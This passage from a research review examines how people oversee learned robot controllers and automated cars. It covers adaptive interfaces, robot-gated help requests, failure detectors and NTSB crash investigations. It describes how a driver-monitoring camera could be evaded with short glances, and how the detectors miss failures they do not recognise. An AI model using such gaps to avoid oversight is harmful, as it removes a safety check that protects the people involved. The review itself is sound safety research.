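| Mutual information | 5.83 | 3.33 | 6.08 | 5.58 |

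The comparison was a fixed mapping in the first three rows and a series of random rotations in the last. People rated the adaptive system as improving significantly more than the comparison in every case except ASHA's switches. Their ratings of their own improvement did not differ significantly between the two, although 12 people are too few to rule out a small difference. People who tried ORBIT or the mutual-information method rated their own improvement above the neutral score of 4 on average, even with the comparison interfaces, but ASHA's users did not.

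Researchers could separate the two kinds of learning by freezing the adapted mapping and giving it to someone new. They would also need to run the study for longer. Nobody used any of these interfaces for more than about an hour, so the results don't show how experts would perform. Perdikis and colleagues' pilots improved over months with a decoder that rarely changed, and someone with that much practice on a fixed mapping might do better than someone whose mapping keeps adapting.

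### What adaptation costs

A person can't fully learn a mapping that keeps changing. One ASHA user found that staring at the target worked only for the switches on the right, and tried looking further left, then at different corners of the screen. In the next phase, after a new calibration that left out one of the three switches, the arm had the opposite problem. Another user tried looking in different directions but "wasn't sure how it was actually affecting the trajectory". Such experiments also give the software misleading training examples.

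More success doesn't necessarily make people feel more in control. Users reached the target more often with ORBIT than with the fixed interface, but rated ORBIT lower for feeling in control (4.17 against 4.50 out of 7) and for responding as they expected (3.67 against 4.33). With ASHA, ratings for control were slightly higher than with the fixed mapping. None of these differences was significant.

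Unpredictability is a bigger problem in oversight than in moving a dot, because someone stopping a robot in an emergency gets one attempt and can't first explore the corners of the screen to find out what works that day. It seems sensible to let an interface adapt the routine commands but keep the stop command fixed.

Adaptation also needs data before it starts. ASHA's users watched six or eight videos of the robot doing tasks while the webcam recorded their eyes. This assumes that people look at a robot the same way when watching it as when controlling it, and many probably don't. Several users deliberately exaggerated their gaze to correct the arm.

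ORBIT's starting data came from 1,200 attempts by the first author, which would take about six hours at the participants' average pace. When that author used the resulting interface, it began to outperform the fixed one in fewer than 20 attempts and eventually succeeded every time. It worked less well for people whose gaze signals were less like the author's.

Too little data can make an adaptive interface worse than a simple one. In simulation, ORBIT succeeded 95% of the time after learning from 1,000 recorded attempts, 90% after 500 and 69% after 100. The simple directional interface had a success rate of 80%. Adaptation therefore mostly moves the training burden to whoever records the data.

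### Differences between people

Averages hide large differences in how much people benefit. ORBIT most helped people who struggled with the fixed interface, while some who were already good with that interface did slightly worse with ORBIT. In *Short learning curve associated with robotic total knee arthroplasty*, only three of five surgeons reached a stable operating time, after 4, 10 and 18 operations.

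In *GUIDE*, Zhang, Ji and colleagues (2024) looked for the source of such differences among 50 people with no relevant training. Each person watched a learning agent play three games and rated it continuously for ten minutes by moving a mouse pointer up and down a scale. The software added each rating to the game's reward, so the agent learned from both. Meanwhile, a second network learned to imitate the person's ratings, and it supplied the ratings for another ten minutes after the person stopped.

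On the two harder games, finding treasure in a maze and chasing an opponent, agents with human guidance had success rates up to 30% higher than agents using the same algorithm without it. Before the games, everyone took six short cognitive tests, including tests of reaction time, mental rotation of shapes and predicting where a moving ball would go. The 15 people with the highest scores trained better agents than the group as a whole. Scores on the mental rotation test and a similar test of fitting shapes together were the best predictors of how well a person's agent performed.

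The strength of the link is unclear because the overall correlation coefficient in the paper is greater than 1, which is impossible. The software may also have caused some of the differences. People with faster reactions did better in the chasing game, but the software matched everyone's ratings to the action one second earlier. A slower person's ratings would have been matched to the wrong moment, so measuring each person's delay might help more than selecting people with fast reactions.

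These people were also teaching the agent, which played its test games without them. The study didn't test whether good spatial reasoning also helps people steer or monitor a robot, though it may well. It also didn't test whether people who scored lower would catch up with practice, which an employer would need to know when deciding whether to select people for this ability or train them.

### Keeping the skill and preparing for failures

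The race times of Korik and colleagues' pilot provide some evidence on how well people retain a skill between periods of use. Over ten sessions in 2019, the pilot's average time fell from 255 to 191 seconds. When training resumed for the 2020 competition, the average started at 214 seconds, so by this measure the pilot had kept nearly two thirds of the earlier improvement. After 13 sessions over 18 days, the average was 181 seconds, better than the pilot's best in 2019.

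One person's results are only suggestive, and the researchers recalibrated the decoder between competitions and added a new training game. The pilot's times had also got worse just before the 2019 race, so some of the loss came before the break. Prosthesis researchers have tested retention over shorter gaps. *Evaluation of EMG pattern recognition for upper limb prosthesis control*, for example, describes retesting two people a week after training. A week is too short a gap to guide refresher training for someone who steps in once a year, the kind of operator Bainbridge worried about.

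Brain–computer interface pilots also had trouble reproducing a practised skill under pressure. Korik and colleagues found that their pilot got slower as both competitions approached, and they suspect that stress and fatigue changed the brain signals the decoder relied on. Perdikis and colleagues' first pilot set the competition record of 90 seconds in the qualifying round, but briefly lost control in the final and took 190 seconds, longer than the 162 seconds it would have taken with no commands at all. An emergency takeover is likely to be stressful too, so scores in calm practice probably overstate how well a trainee would do in one.

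It is less clear whether practising on a reliable system leaves people unprepared for its failures. One person in the rotated-mouse study reported losing focus after an easy block of attempts and then finding the harder blocks more difficult, but that is a single comment. Naughton and colleagues taught their students how to recover from faults, such as losing control of the arm after pressing too hard, but had no comparison group without this instruction. To test the question properly, researchers would train two groups to the same level of skill, one on a system that sometimes fails and one on a reliable system, and then give both a failure that neither had seen.

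## Experiments on predicting a robot's failures and stepping in

To prevent a robot's failure, a person has to predict what its controller will do next. People might learn to do this by watching the robot, experimenting with it or reading explanations of its behaviour. Alternatively, software could monitor the robot and alert the person when it needs help.

### Watching and experimenting

People readily form theories about a controller they are watching. In *Can you see how I learn?*, Hilpert, Hou and colleagues (2025) showed 43 people videos of two controllers at the beginning, middle and end of training. One was learning to clean up dirt without breaking furniture, and the other to push medication to a target. Viewers described the controllers' goals and knowledge, and how the controllers made decisions and learned. The researchers sorted 832 of these statements into themes but don't report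 how many were correct, so it's unclear whether the viewers could have predicted a mistake.

In *Actionable AI* (Boulard, Viswanathan and colleagues, 2025), 22 pairs of non-experts played a game in which a trained network moved a cart left and right to keep a pole balanced on it. One player could move and resize two circles that affected the cart. The other could see the gates the cart had to pass and told the first player where the cart needed to go. Nobody explained what the circles did. The pairs watched three games with the circles fixed, then had 30 minutes to play and experiment.

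Fourteen pairs learned to pass more than one gate in a row on average, and the best pair passed 79 of 86 gates. Of the 22 people who controlled the circles, 20 developed a usable idea of what the circles did, although it was sometimes wrong.

Each circle pulls the cart towards it, which tips the pole the other way. The network then drives the cart away from the circle to get back under the pole. Some players mistakenly thought the circles pushed the cart away. Players who believe this will often predict the cart's movement correctly, but they have no reason to expect a large circle to topple the pole. In the researchers' own trials with large fixed circles, the pole fell every time.

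This kind of understanding may be enough for steering in familiar conditions, but an auditor also has to judge unfamiliar ones. Pairs won 4 of the 15 games they played right after reaching a new level, with more gates and disturbances such as wind, compared with 21 of the 48 games that followed other wins. The new levels were harder, so mistaken ideas may explain only part of the difference.

Good scores were also weak evidence of understanding, because the network handled much of the task itself. One pair passed 12 gates on their first attempt without touching the circles, but never passed more than three in a row after that.

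### Explaining the controller

Researchers have also tried to explain controllers directly. A saliency map highlights the parts of an image that most affected a network's choice. A strategy summary shows clips of the moments when the choice mattered most. One way to find them is to compare the rewards *Q*(*s*, *a*) that the controller expects from each action *a* in state *s*:

importance(*s*) = max *Q*(*s*, *a*) − min *Q*(*s*, *a*)

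If a car's expected value is 10 for braking and −50 for accelerating, the importance is 60. On an empty road, where the values might be 9 and 10, the importance is 1.

In 2018 Sandy Huang and colleagues found that showing people a controller's critical states, where choosing the right action matters most, helped them decide whether to use it and when to take over. In 2020 Tobias Huber and colleagues showed people clips of Pac-Man agents. Clips of important moments improved people's understanding more than randomly chosen clips did, but adding saliency maps mostly made no significant difference.

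More recent explanations use words. In *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models*, Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2025) copy an agent's behaviour into a decision tree, which chooses an action through a series of yes-or-no questions. They then find the questions that lead to the agent's current action, and a language model turns those questions into an explanation.

In one experiment, 29 people watched agents in a simulated search-and-rescue task. Each person predicted an agent's next move, read an explanation and predicted again. The odds of a correct prediction were about four times as high with tree-based explanations as with none, which would raise a 50% chance of being right to about 80%.

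When the language model was given a sequence of the agent's states and actions instead of the tree, its explanations probably made people worse at predicting than they would have been with no explanation. The researchers don't report testing this directly, but the odds of a correct prediction were 14 times as high with the tree-based explanations as with these. The sequence-based explanations tended to rest on the assumption that an agent would clear rubble and rescue victims, even when it was ignoring the rubble to search more rooms. In a separate check of 20 ambiguous situations involving searching agents, none of them identified the agent's strategy.

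Yet people showed no significant preference between the two kinds of explanation and couldn't reliably spot false statements. In interviews, some said they had noticed that an explanation didn't match the agent's strategy but still liked it as much or more. The study didn't measure confidence, but its results give good reason not to judge explanations by how helpful people find them.

The agents in these tests followed hand-written rules, which are probably easier for a decision tree to copy than a neural network is. The method also can't yet handle camera images. *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2025) reports a similar benefit for learned controllers, in a search-and-rescue scenario with four agents and four tasks. People answered more prediction questions correctly with its explanations than with a simpler kind, probably because its explanations covered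 both the certain and the uncertain conditions for each task. In both studies people read first and answered afterwards, but someone overseeing a moving robot would have to read and watch at the same time.

### Deciding when to step in

A person who predicts trouble must still decide whether to intervene or give the robot a chance to recover. Jiang, Sikka and colleagues (2026), in *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention*, had 27 people supervise a simulated robot exploring four tunnels. In each tunnel, everyone saw the same recording until they intervened. They could intervene once per tunnel, by marking a point for the robot to drive to. The researchers had designed a failure into every recording.

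Novices stepped in significantly earlier than people with more experience. The novices responded to obvious signs, such as the robot stalling near a wall, while the experienced group gave it more time to free itself. Waiting avoids unnecessary interventions, but only makes sense if the robot can wait safely. The experienced group had only five people. Every recording contained a failure, so the study can't show how often people would miss a rare one.

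In human-gated intervention, a person decides when to step in. The person has to watch continuously, which becomes harder with several robots. In robot-gated intervention, software decides when to hand over control, so the person can do something else until then.

Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues (2021), in *ThriftyDAgger*, describe a robot-gated method that looks for two kinds of trouble, unfamiliar situations and familiar ones in which the robot is likely to fail. A ring jammed against a peg, for example, may be a familiar sight but still needs a person's help. The method works as follows:

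1. Five networks learn the task from different random samples of a person's demonstrations. In a new situation, the software measures how much their proposed actions vary. This variance is the situation's novelty.
2. Another network estimates the chance *q* that the robot will complete the task from its current state. The risk is 1 − *q*.
3. The software calls the person if novelty is above a threshold δₕ or risk is above a threshold βₕ.
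4. The person keeps control until the robot's proposed action is close to the person's own and the risk has fallen below a lower threshold, βᵣ.

The threshold for returning control to the robot is lower than the one for calling the person, so that the robot doesn't take over after a brief dip in risk and then call the person back a second later.

Hoque and colleagues set the first two thresholds from a budget, the share of time steps at which the robot may call for help. With a budget of 1%, each threshold is set so that 1% of the states visited so far exceed it. Either novelty or risk can trigger a call, so the robot can call for help at nearly 2% of steps in total. In one test, novelty triggered calls at 1.15% of steps and risk at 0.79%.

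This makes the robot's demands on the person predictable, but the thresholds depend on how often the person is available, not on how dangerous the situation is. If the robot needed help in 5% of its usual states, a 1% budget would leave most of those states unflagged, so operators can't assume the robot is safe just because it hasn't called for help.

With a person available to help, a trained robot put a ring over a peg in all 20 attempts when it used both novelty and risk, 18 with novelty alone and 12 with risk alone. It also succeeded in all 20 when the person decided when to intervene, so the main benefit of the measures with a single robot was that the person didn't have to watch.

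### One person and three robots

Hoque and colleagues then had ten people supervise three simulated robots doing the ring task. Each person tried one human-gated and three robot-gated methods, in random order. With the human-gated method, HG-DAgger, they watched all three robots and intervened when they thought it necessary. With the robot-gated methods, they played a card-matching game until a chime called them to a robot.

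SafeDAgger, the oldest of the robot-gated methods, calls the person when it predicts that the robot's action would differ too much from what the person would do. LazyDAgger uses a similar test but leaves the person in control for longer.

| | Rings placed | Card pairs found | Interventions | Time controlling a robot | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HG-DAgger (human-gated) | 5.1 | no card game | 10.6 | 533 s | 793 s |
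| SafeDAgger | 3.0 | 17.7 | 22.1 | 448 s | 613 s |
| LazyDAgger | 5.1 | 20.9 | 10.0 | 415 s | 610 s |
| ThriftyDAgger | 9.2 | 33.0 | 7.9 | 365 s | 626 s |

With ThriftyDAgger, the robots placed 80% more rings than with the human-gated method, even though the person was also playing cards. But robot-gating alone didn't help, since LazyDAgger only matched the human-gated method and SafeDAgger did worse. Participants found SafeDAgger's frequent calls frustrating and felt that the robots kept asking for help in similar situations.

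Frequent calls are costly because people need time to switch tasks. Hoque and colleagues define the burden on the person as

*B* = *C*(*L* + *I*)

where *C* is the number of interventions, *L* is the time lost in switching to and from each one, and *I* is its average length. People made 234 control actions with SafeDAgger and 179 with ThriftyDAgger, a difference of 55. If each switch also cost the equivalent of ten actions, the burdens would be 455 and 258, a difference of 197.

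Even with ThriftyDAgger, people spent 58% of the session controlling robots, so three robots were a lot of work. The simulator also paused for each keypress while a person was in control, so slow reactions mattered less than they would on a road. Participants had only one practice attempt with the robot-gated interface and a few minutes with the human-gated one, and someone with more practice might get better at watching three robots. The results are fairly strong evidence that a good alert system helps beginners with slow tasks, but much weaker evidence about experts or emergencies.

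### Learning from the operator's choices

Software can also choose which robot in a fleet the operator should help. Swamy, Reddy and colleagues (2019), in *Scaled Autonomy*, train a network to make the choice. The operator first manages four robots, taking control of whichever seems to need it most. The network learns to give each robot a score φ, such that the probability of the operator choosing robot *i* is

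*P*(*i*) = e^φᵢ / Σ e^φⱼ

If the four scores are 2, 1, 0 and 0, the probabilities are about 61%, 22%, 8% and 8%. The formula treats each choice as a comparison. An operator who ignores a robot may think it's fine, or may only think another robot needs help more. In tests with a simulated operator, the network picked the robot the operator would have chosen 79% of the time. A simpler model, trained to separate states where the operator intervened from states where they didn't, did so 32% of the time.

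Twelve people then each managed 12 robots in a video game with hazards and health packs. Every 15 time steps, the software switched them to the robot with the highest score. The robots did significantly better than when people chose for themselves. People found the robots easier to guide with the software, rating ease of guidance 4.5 out of 7 with it and 2.9 without. In a pilot test, the software highlighted the robot it recommended instead of switching people to it, which tended to confuse them.

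Swamy and colleagues also retrained the robots on what people did while controlling them, but the improvement was not statistically significant. More seriously, the network learns the operator's priorities, including any mistaken ones. If someone overlooks a kind of failure with four robots, the network will probably miss it with 12.

In *Robot Learning on the Job*, Liu, Nasiriany and colleagues (2022) let a person decide when to step in, and use each intervention to reduce the need for later ones. In their system, Sirius, an operator watches a robot arm and takes over when it makes a mistake or seems about to. The software regularly retrains the robot on the data from these runs. It gives interventions half the total weight in training, so if they make up 10% of the data, each one counts five times as much as it would without weighting.

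The software also ignores the robot's last 15 actions before each intervention. The operator took about two seconds to react, roughly the time the robot needs for 15 actions, so those actions probably include the mistake.

The operator and robot together completed every task, including inserting gears and packing coffee pods. Over three rounds of retraining, the robot got better at working alone and the operator intervened less. Liu and colleagues report a 27% improvement on real robots over the best earlier methods.

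However, each task had only one operator, who had to watch constantly even as failures became rarer. A missed failure may affect later training, because the software treats actions as acceptable unless an intervention soon follows.

### Failures the software doesn't recognise

The main objection to robot-gated intervention is that software can flag only the failures it recognises. *Policy Optimization Under Imperfect Human Interactions with Agent-Gated Shared Autonomy*, by Xue, An and Yan, gives an example from a driving simulator, where a method that asks for help when its networks are uncertain did not ask when the car was pointing in a dangerous direction. The networks may no longer be uncertain in a dangerous place once the car has been there a few times, even if they still choose the wrong action.

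ThriftyDAgger's separate risk estimate could catch some of these failures, because it can flag a familiar state as risky. But it would miss a state that looks both familiar and safe. For example, a robot that had learned to grip plastic cups might break a glass that looked just like them.

*Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (2025) describes FIPER, a detector that raises an alarm only when the robot's observations are unusual and its possible actions vary widely. FIPER predicted 91% of failures. A version that responds to either sign alone catches more failures, and catches them sooner, but raises more false alarms. The researchers suggest using this version when a failure could hurt someone or break something expensive.

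How much the missed failures matter depends partly on what the operator is doing. Suppose a robot fails 100 times and the detector flags 91 in time. An operator busy with other work misses the remaining nine. An operator who has no detector but watches constantly and notices 80% of failures misses 20, so relying on the detector is better unless the nine failures it misses are much more harmful. An operator who used the detector and still noticed 80% of the failures it missed would miss only about two. That is probably too optimistic, because people have less reason to watch carefully once the alarms usually work.

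Software can also learn from people when to call for help. *Robot-Gated Interactive Imitation Learning with Adaptive Intervention Mechanism* (2025) describes a method that learns from a person's decisions to intervene and makes fewer requests as the robot improves. But Xue and colleagues found that software trained to imitate such decisions called for help when a car was driving safely, probably because people had been too cautious near hazards.

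In the researchers' own method, after each time the software requests help, a person judges whether the request was justified and whether the intervention went better than the previous one. They tested this on students who drove a simulated car by keyboard, with random delays to imitate remote control.

| | Share of steps involving the person | Safety violations during training | Success rate afterwards, driving alone |
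|---|---|---|---|
| Two human-gated methods | 100% | 63 and 64 | 17% and 19% |
| Calls for help when uncertain | 87% | 55 | 0% |
| Imitates people's interventions | 47% | 66 | 0% |
| Learns from people's judgements | 40% | 51 | 40% |

The new method had the fewest safety violations and the least human involvement. The researchers ran each method only three times, so small differences in violations may not mean much, but the large difference in driving success is more convincing. Missed failures are still harder to correct than false alarms, because people directly judge the software's requests but not its decisions to make no request.

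How early an alarm comes also matters. *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (2026), which describes a detector that reads a robot controller's internal values, defines when a failure begins. Suppose the robot has lifted a cup by step 40 in nine out of ten successful attempts. If it never lifts the cup in another attempt, the failure begins at step 40, or when it last lost its grip, if that was earlier. Researchers can then measure how much warning each alarm gives, instead of counting any alarm before the end of the attempt as a success.

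Operators can also check a robot's record on similar tasks. *How Users Understand Robot Foundation Model Performance through Task Success Rates* (2026) gives the example of a robot that estimates it can pour corn into a pan eight times out of ten, but has succeeded at the similar task of pouring milk only three times out of five. The record includes failures that the robot's software didn't predict, so it can show operators that they should watch more closely, but not when the next failure will happen.

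Tests of failure detectors rarely include the operators who would respond to them, but in *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help*, Jiang, Paris and colleagues (2026) had people supervise a physical robot on three exploration missions with different alert systems. A simple system called for help if the robot had moved less than four centimetres in 12 seconds or had explored nothing new in 10 seconds. The researchers' system instead learned from 134 simulated missions to call for help when the robot was unlikely to make progress alone and a person could probably help.

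Jiang and colleagues report that the learned system made exploration more efficient, reduced unnecessary alerts, and helped novices without making experts perform worse. The benefit to novices is encouraging because they are the most likely to misjudge when to step in. But the system defines progress as exploring new ground, so although it is suited to detecting a stuck robot, it would count one heading quickly towards a steep drop as making good progress.

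Even a timely alarm is little use if whoever responds to it can't fix the problem. *Body and Soul* (2026) describes an AI system that supervises the network controlling a robot. The robot failed 48 scenes both with and without the supervisor, even though the supervisor stepped in during 46 of them. In a separate check of 35 failed steps, the robot recovered from only 11 after the supervisor intervened. The problems it didn't recover from included dropped objects and repeated failures to find the target. A person who could move the arm by hand might have rescued more of these attempts.

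## Evidence from drivers and remote operators of automated cars

The driver of an automated car has a steering wheel and pedals, and usually years of practice with both. Driving is therefore a good test of whether people notice a problem in time when they already know how to fix it. Most automated cars on sale have partial automation, also called Level 2, in which the car steers and controls its speed but the driver must watch the road throughout. At Level 3, the driver may do something else until the car signals them to take over.

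### How long it takes to take over

In a typical takeover experiment, a volunteer sits in a driving simulator while the car drives itself. The volunteer may be watching the road, reading or using a phone. Then the car meets something it can't handle, such as a crashed vehicle blocking the lane, or it issues a takeover request. The researchers measure how long the volunteer takes to brake, steer or press a button to regain control.

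*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies of takeover time with 4,556 participants. The average takeover time was 2.72 seconds, but averages for individual test conditions ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. Only five studies used a real car. In nearly all the others, the simulated car probably followed a hand-written script, so the results measure how people respond to a failure but not what kinds of failure a learned controller produces.

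| Condition | Average change in takeover time |
|---|---|
| More time available before the car reaches its limit | +1.35 s |
| Holding a device, such as a phone | +1.33 s |
| Eyes closed beforehand | +1.19 s |
| Other traffic nearby | +0.49 s |
| Visual task with nothing in the hands | +0.29 s |
| Able to anticipate the request | −0.54 s |
| Takeover request instead of none | −0.58 s |
| Second takeover instead of first | −1.00 s |
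| Sound or vibration instead of a visual request alone | −1.41 s |

The figures for closed eyes, traffic, anticipation, and sound or vibration each come from five or fewer studies. The effect of holding a device has better support, and it matters on a motorway, where a car at 70 mph travels about 42 metres in 1.33 seconds.

People also took longer to take over when they had more time. An earlier review that Zhang and colleagues describe found the same, and that drivers with more time took over better. According to that review, less than seven seconds is too little time for a fully distracted driver to take over.

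Takeover time is a poor measure of how well a driver understands the situation because it ends at the driver's first action. A driver can grab the wheel in a second without knowing whether the next lane is free. To choose a good response, they also have to find the hazard, judge how fast it is moving and check the traffic around them.

*Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026), a report by the US National Transportation Safety Board, describes a simulator experiment by Horrey and Wickens that gives some idea of how long this takes. People drove manually and sometimes looked down at a display. Occasionally a hazard appeared just after they looked up, leaving about 2.5 seconds to avoid a collision. After glances of less than 1.1 seconds, they responded in 1.5 seconds on average and never crashed. After glances of more than 1.6 seconds, they took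 2 seconds and sometimes crashed. Their eyes were on the road and their hands were free to steer in both cases, so they probably spent the extra half second working out what was happening.

Martens and Zhang (2020) point out in *Transition from automated to manual driving* that averages also hide the slowest drivers, who are the most likely to crash. In the studies that reported both mean and median takeover times, the mean was about 12% higher because a few drivers took much longer than the rest. If individual times follow a log-normal distribution with that ratio of mean to median and a mean of 2.72 seconds, about one driver in 15 takes longer than five seconds and one in 70 takes longer than seven.

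### Practice and warnings

The best estimate of the effect of practice is that people take over one second faster the second time than the first. That saves 31 metres at 70 mph, a large gain from one rehearsal. But the second takeover usually comes soon after the first, when people are expecting another. Being able to anticipate a request saved about half a second by itself, so some of the improvement probably comes from readiness rather than skill. A driver who rehearsed once may not still be a second faster after a year of uneventful commuting.

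Drivers also need to learn what the system can't do. The Wall Street Journal's *Hands-Free Driving Systems Confuse Drivers, but Carmakers Push for More* describes confidential research that Ford carried out in 2018 and 2019 while developing BlueCruise, its hands-free Level 2 system. Some drivers misunderstood features, stopped watching the road or failed to respond to warnings. Ford says it improved the dashboard graphics and messages before launch and has found no sign of confusion since.

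Attention monitoring is supposed to catch drivers who stop watching. A camera follows the driver's eyes, and the car warns them if they look away for too long. Zhang and colleagues' results suggest that such warnings should include sound or vibration, but those results concern requests to take over, which people have an immediate reason to obey. An attention warning usually comes when nothing is wrong. To measure the benefit of attention warnings, researchers would need to compare how many hazards drivers miss with and without them. Crash investigations provide weaker evidence because they examine only cases in which supervision failed.

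### A crash in San Antonio

On the night of 24 February 2024, a driver was heading home to Houston in a Ford Mustang Mach-E with BlueCruise engaged, following directions to a charging station. A Honda had stopped in the middle lane of Interstate 10. NTSB investigators reconstructed the trip from the driver's account and from data stored in the car or sent to Ford.

| Time before impact | What happened |
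|---|---|
| About 30 minutes | The driver left a friend's home in San Antonio. |
| 15½ to 5½ minutes | The car switched several times between manual driving, cruise control and BlueCruise. It twice displayed a message to hold the wheel, and the driver did so within two seconds each time. |
| 29 seconds | A chime and a message warned the driver, who had looked away from the road for at least five seconds. |
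| 12 seconds | The driver had a clear line of sight to the Honda, about 400 metres ahead. |
| 8 seconds | The car gave another warning after the driver had again looked away for at least five seconds. The Honda was about 270 metres ahead. |
| Last 5 seconds | The driver looked at the central screen for 1.4 seconds, the road for 0.4, the screen for 1.6, the road for 0.4, the screen for 1.0 and the road for 0.2. |
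| Impact | The Ford hit the Honda at 74.7 mph. Neither the driver nor the car had braked or swerved. |

The Honda's driver died. The Ford's driver told police, "I saw a black thing, and that's about all."

The driver still had enough time to stop when the car gave its last warning. If the driver had looked up then, recognised the danger and braked after the average 2.72 seconds, the car would have travelled about 91 metres before braking. It would have needed another 64 metres to stop, assuming it braked as hard as investigators consider typical on a dry road. It would therefore have stopped after about 155 metres, more than 100 metres short of the Honda.

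When the driver first glanced at the road in the last five seconds, the Honda was about 120 metres away. A driver with an average reaction time could not have stopped before hitting it, but might have swerved or hit it at a lower speed. The glances were also too short for the driver to notice a hazard reliably. In a laboratory study cited by the NTSB, people who watched brief clips of driving missed sudden, obvious hazards 57% of the time when only 1% of the clips contained a hazard.

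The camera system still classified the driver as attentive throughout those five seconds, with medium to high confidence. It counted a driver as distracted only after five continuous seconds of looking away, and a glance at the road as short as 0.2 seconds could restart the count. A driver could therefore look away for 4.8 seconds, glance up for 0.2 and repeat this indefinitely, spending 96% of the time looking away without getting a warning.

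The car's other safeguards did not help either. Ford had programmed the cruise control not to slow down for stationary vehicles at speeds above 65 mph, because it might mistake signs or bridges for cars and brake suddenly. Automatic emergency braking could still have activated, but Ford told investigators that it would not expect the system to have a high enough confidence level at that speed in the dark. The owner's manual did not specifically mention the 65 mph rule. The driver had covered nearly 12,000 miles in the car, but experience can't teach drivers about a limit they have never encountered.

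BlueCruise was therefore at least partly hand-written, although the software that recognised vehicles in the camera images was probably a neural network. This makes the crash imperfect evidence about learned controllers. Ford's engineers knew the 65 mph rule and could have told drivers about it, but a neural network's failures are harder to foresee.

The NTSB concluded that the driver had relied too much on the automation and that the system's inability to detect the Honda contributed to the crash. In *NTSB says ‘automation overreliance’ contributed to fatal SUV crashes in 2024*, Skores (2026) reports Ford's response that the investigation had found no quality defects or equipment failures. These statements are compatible, since the equipment may have worked as designed but depended on attention that the driver wasn't giving.

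### Looking ahead without watching

Eight days later, another Mach-E using BlueCruise hit two stopped cars in Philadelphia and killed both their drivers. The Mach-E's driver was drunk and travelling at 72 mph in a 45 mph zone. The camera system recorded the driver as looking at the road for the last five seconds before the crash, but its one photograph showed what looked like a phone at the top of the steering wheel. NTSB investigators tested another person in the same model of car with a phone in that position. Whenever the person looked at the phone, the system classified them as looking through the windscreen.

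Euro NCAP, a European programme that rates car safety, has stricter requirements for the top rating:

- a warning after three seconds of looking away, instead of Ford's five;
- detection of repeated glances that add up to 10 seconds away from the road within 30 seconds;
- a look at the road of at least two seconds before that count restarts;
- detection of a phone held at the top of the steering wheel.

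NTSB estimates that the San Antonio driver looked away for 14 to 20 of the last 30 seconds, so a system that met these requirements should have detected the repeated glances. Another warning might not have prevented the crash, since the driver had already looked back at the screen after two. BlueCruise can also slow the car, but only if the driver keeps looking away through a series of increasingly urgent warnings, and a brief glance at the road was enough to avoid that. Slowing the car after repeated distraction would give drivers a stronger incentive to watch the road, but braking on a motorway is also risky.

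The European Union has required distraction warnings in new car models since 2024 and in all new cars since July 2026. The United States has no equivalent standard. In March 2026, NTSB recommended that the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US regulator, require monitoring that detects repeated glances and distinguishes looking at a phone from looking at the road. In 2020, NTSB had already asked NHTSA to develop monitoring standards, but it can only make recommendations. NTSB board member Thomas Chapman accused the regulator of a "lack of leadership", according to David Shepardson of Reuters.

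### Supervising learned driving software

Tesla's Full Self-Driving more closely resembles the other learned controllers in this field because neural networks do most of the driving. Despite its name, the version sold to car owners is a Level 2 system that a driver must supervise. Its software is supposed to detect when glare, fog or dust has impaired the cameras and alert the driver to take over.

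In nine crashes that NHTSA examined, this warning came immediately before the crash or not at all. One of the crashes killed a pedestrian. In March 2026, the regulator upgraded its investigation, which covers about 3.2 million vehicles, to an engineering analysis, often the last step before a recall. Tesla had changed the warning software after the pedestrian's death, but the change would have affected only three of the nine crashes, according to Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions*.

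These crashes are stronger evidence against relying on the car's warnings than against human supervision in general. The investigation covers only cases that ended in a crash, and fog or glare may also have made the road hard for the drivers to see. Outsiders can't check much of the evidence. Land Line's *Tesla ‘self-driving’ feature under scrutiny as feds ramp up investigation* found that nearly all of the 55 documents on the regulator's investigation page were fully redacted or contained requests for redaction.

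Interventions can also cause crashes, because a control that always lets the person override the software can't prevent the person's own mistakes. In July 2026, the NTSB found that a Tesla driver in Texas had overridden the automation by fully pressing the accelerator before the car hit a house and killed a 76-year-old woman. Campbell (2026), in *NTSB investigators confirm Tesla driver overrode Full Self-Driving system in fatal crash*, identifies the system as Full Self-Driving, while Law360's *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says* calls it Autopilot, the name of an older, simpler Tesla system.

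### What crash reports leave out

Since July 2021, NHTSA has required carmakers to report certain crashes if a Level 2 system was in use within 30 seconds of the crash. These crashes include those that kill someone, send someone to hospital or set off an airbag. By December 2025, Tesla had reported 2,439 such crashes, about 85% of the total. Ford had reported 35, and nine carmakers had reported fewer than ten each.

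These numbers don't show that Tesla's system is the most dangerous, because companies learn of crashes in different ways. Tesla learned of 83% of its reported crashes from data that its cars send automatically. Ford learned of the San Antonio crash two weeks later from the driver's post on an owners' forum, and of the Philadelphia crash a month afterwards from NTSB. NTSB concluded that the database probably misses many crashes. Tesla's reports may be incomplete too, since NHTSA believes that problems with the company's data and labelling could have hidden some crashes relevant to the agency's investigation.

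Even when a carmaker knows about a crash, the car may not have recorded what the driver and the automation were doing. In San Antonio, the module that should have stored BlueCruise's sensor data and camera images recorded nothing about the crash. The European Union requires new cars to record the state of their safety systems for the 30 seconds before a crash. NHTSA planned to propose recording more data about partial automation but dropped the plan in 2025.

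Ford says that drivers have covered a billion miles hands-free with BlueCruise (Dnistran, *Ford’s BlueCruise Driving Assist System Hits 1 Billion Hands-Free Miles*). Its reports to NHTSA up to December 2025 include three fatal crashes. Dividing three by a billion miles would give a misleading rate, because the reports may be incomplete, also cover hands-on use, and end months before drivers reached a billion miles. Hands-free driving also works only on selected highways, so the rate wouldn't be comparable with that of ordinary driving.

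Crash reports don't show how often supervision succeeded, because when a driver brakes in time there is usually no crash to report. Thirty crashes could result from 3,000 failures of which drivers caught 99%, or from 60 failures of which they caught half. Counting takeovers wouldn't be enough either, because drivers also take over to leave the motorway or because they feel nervous. Investigators would need to estimate what the car would have done without the driver, perhaps by replaying the recorded situation in a simulator.

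Comparing similar cars avoids some of these problems, because it measures how safe the driver and the automation are together. In 2024 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a US research body funded by insurers, found that cars with Level 2 systems did not have lower crash rates than similar cars that had only crash-avoidance features such as automatic braking. This is evidence against assuming that supervised automation makes driving safer, but the study covered Nissan and BMW cars from 2013 to 2019. Their driving software was probably mostly hand-written, so the result may not apply to newer learned systems.

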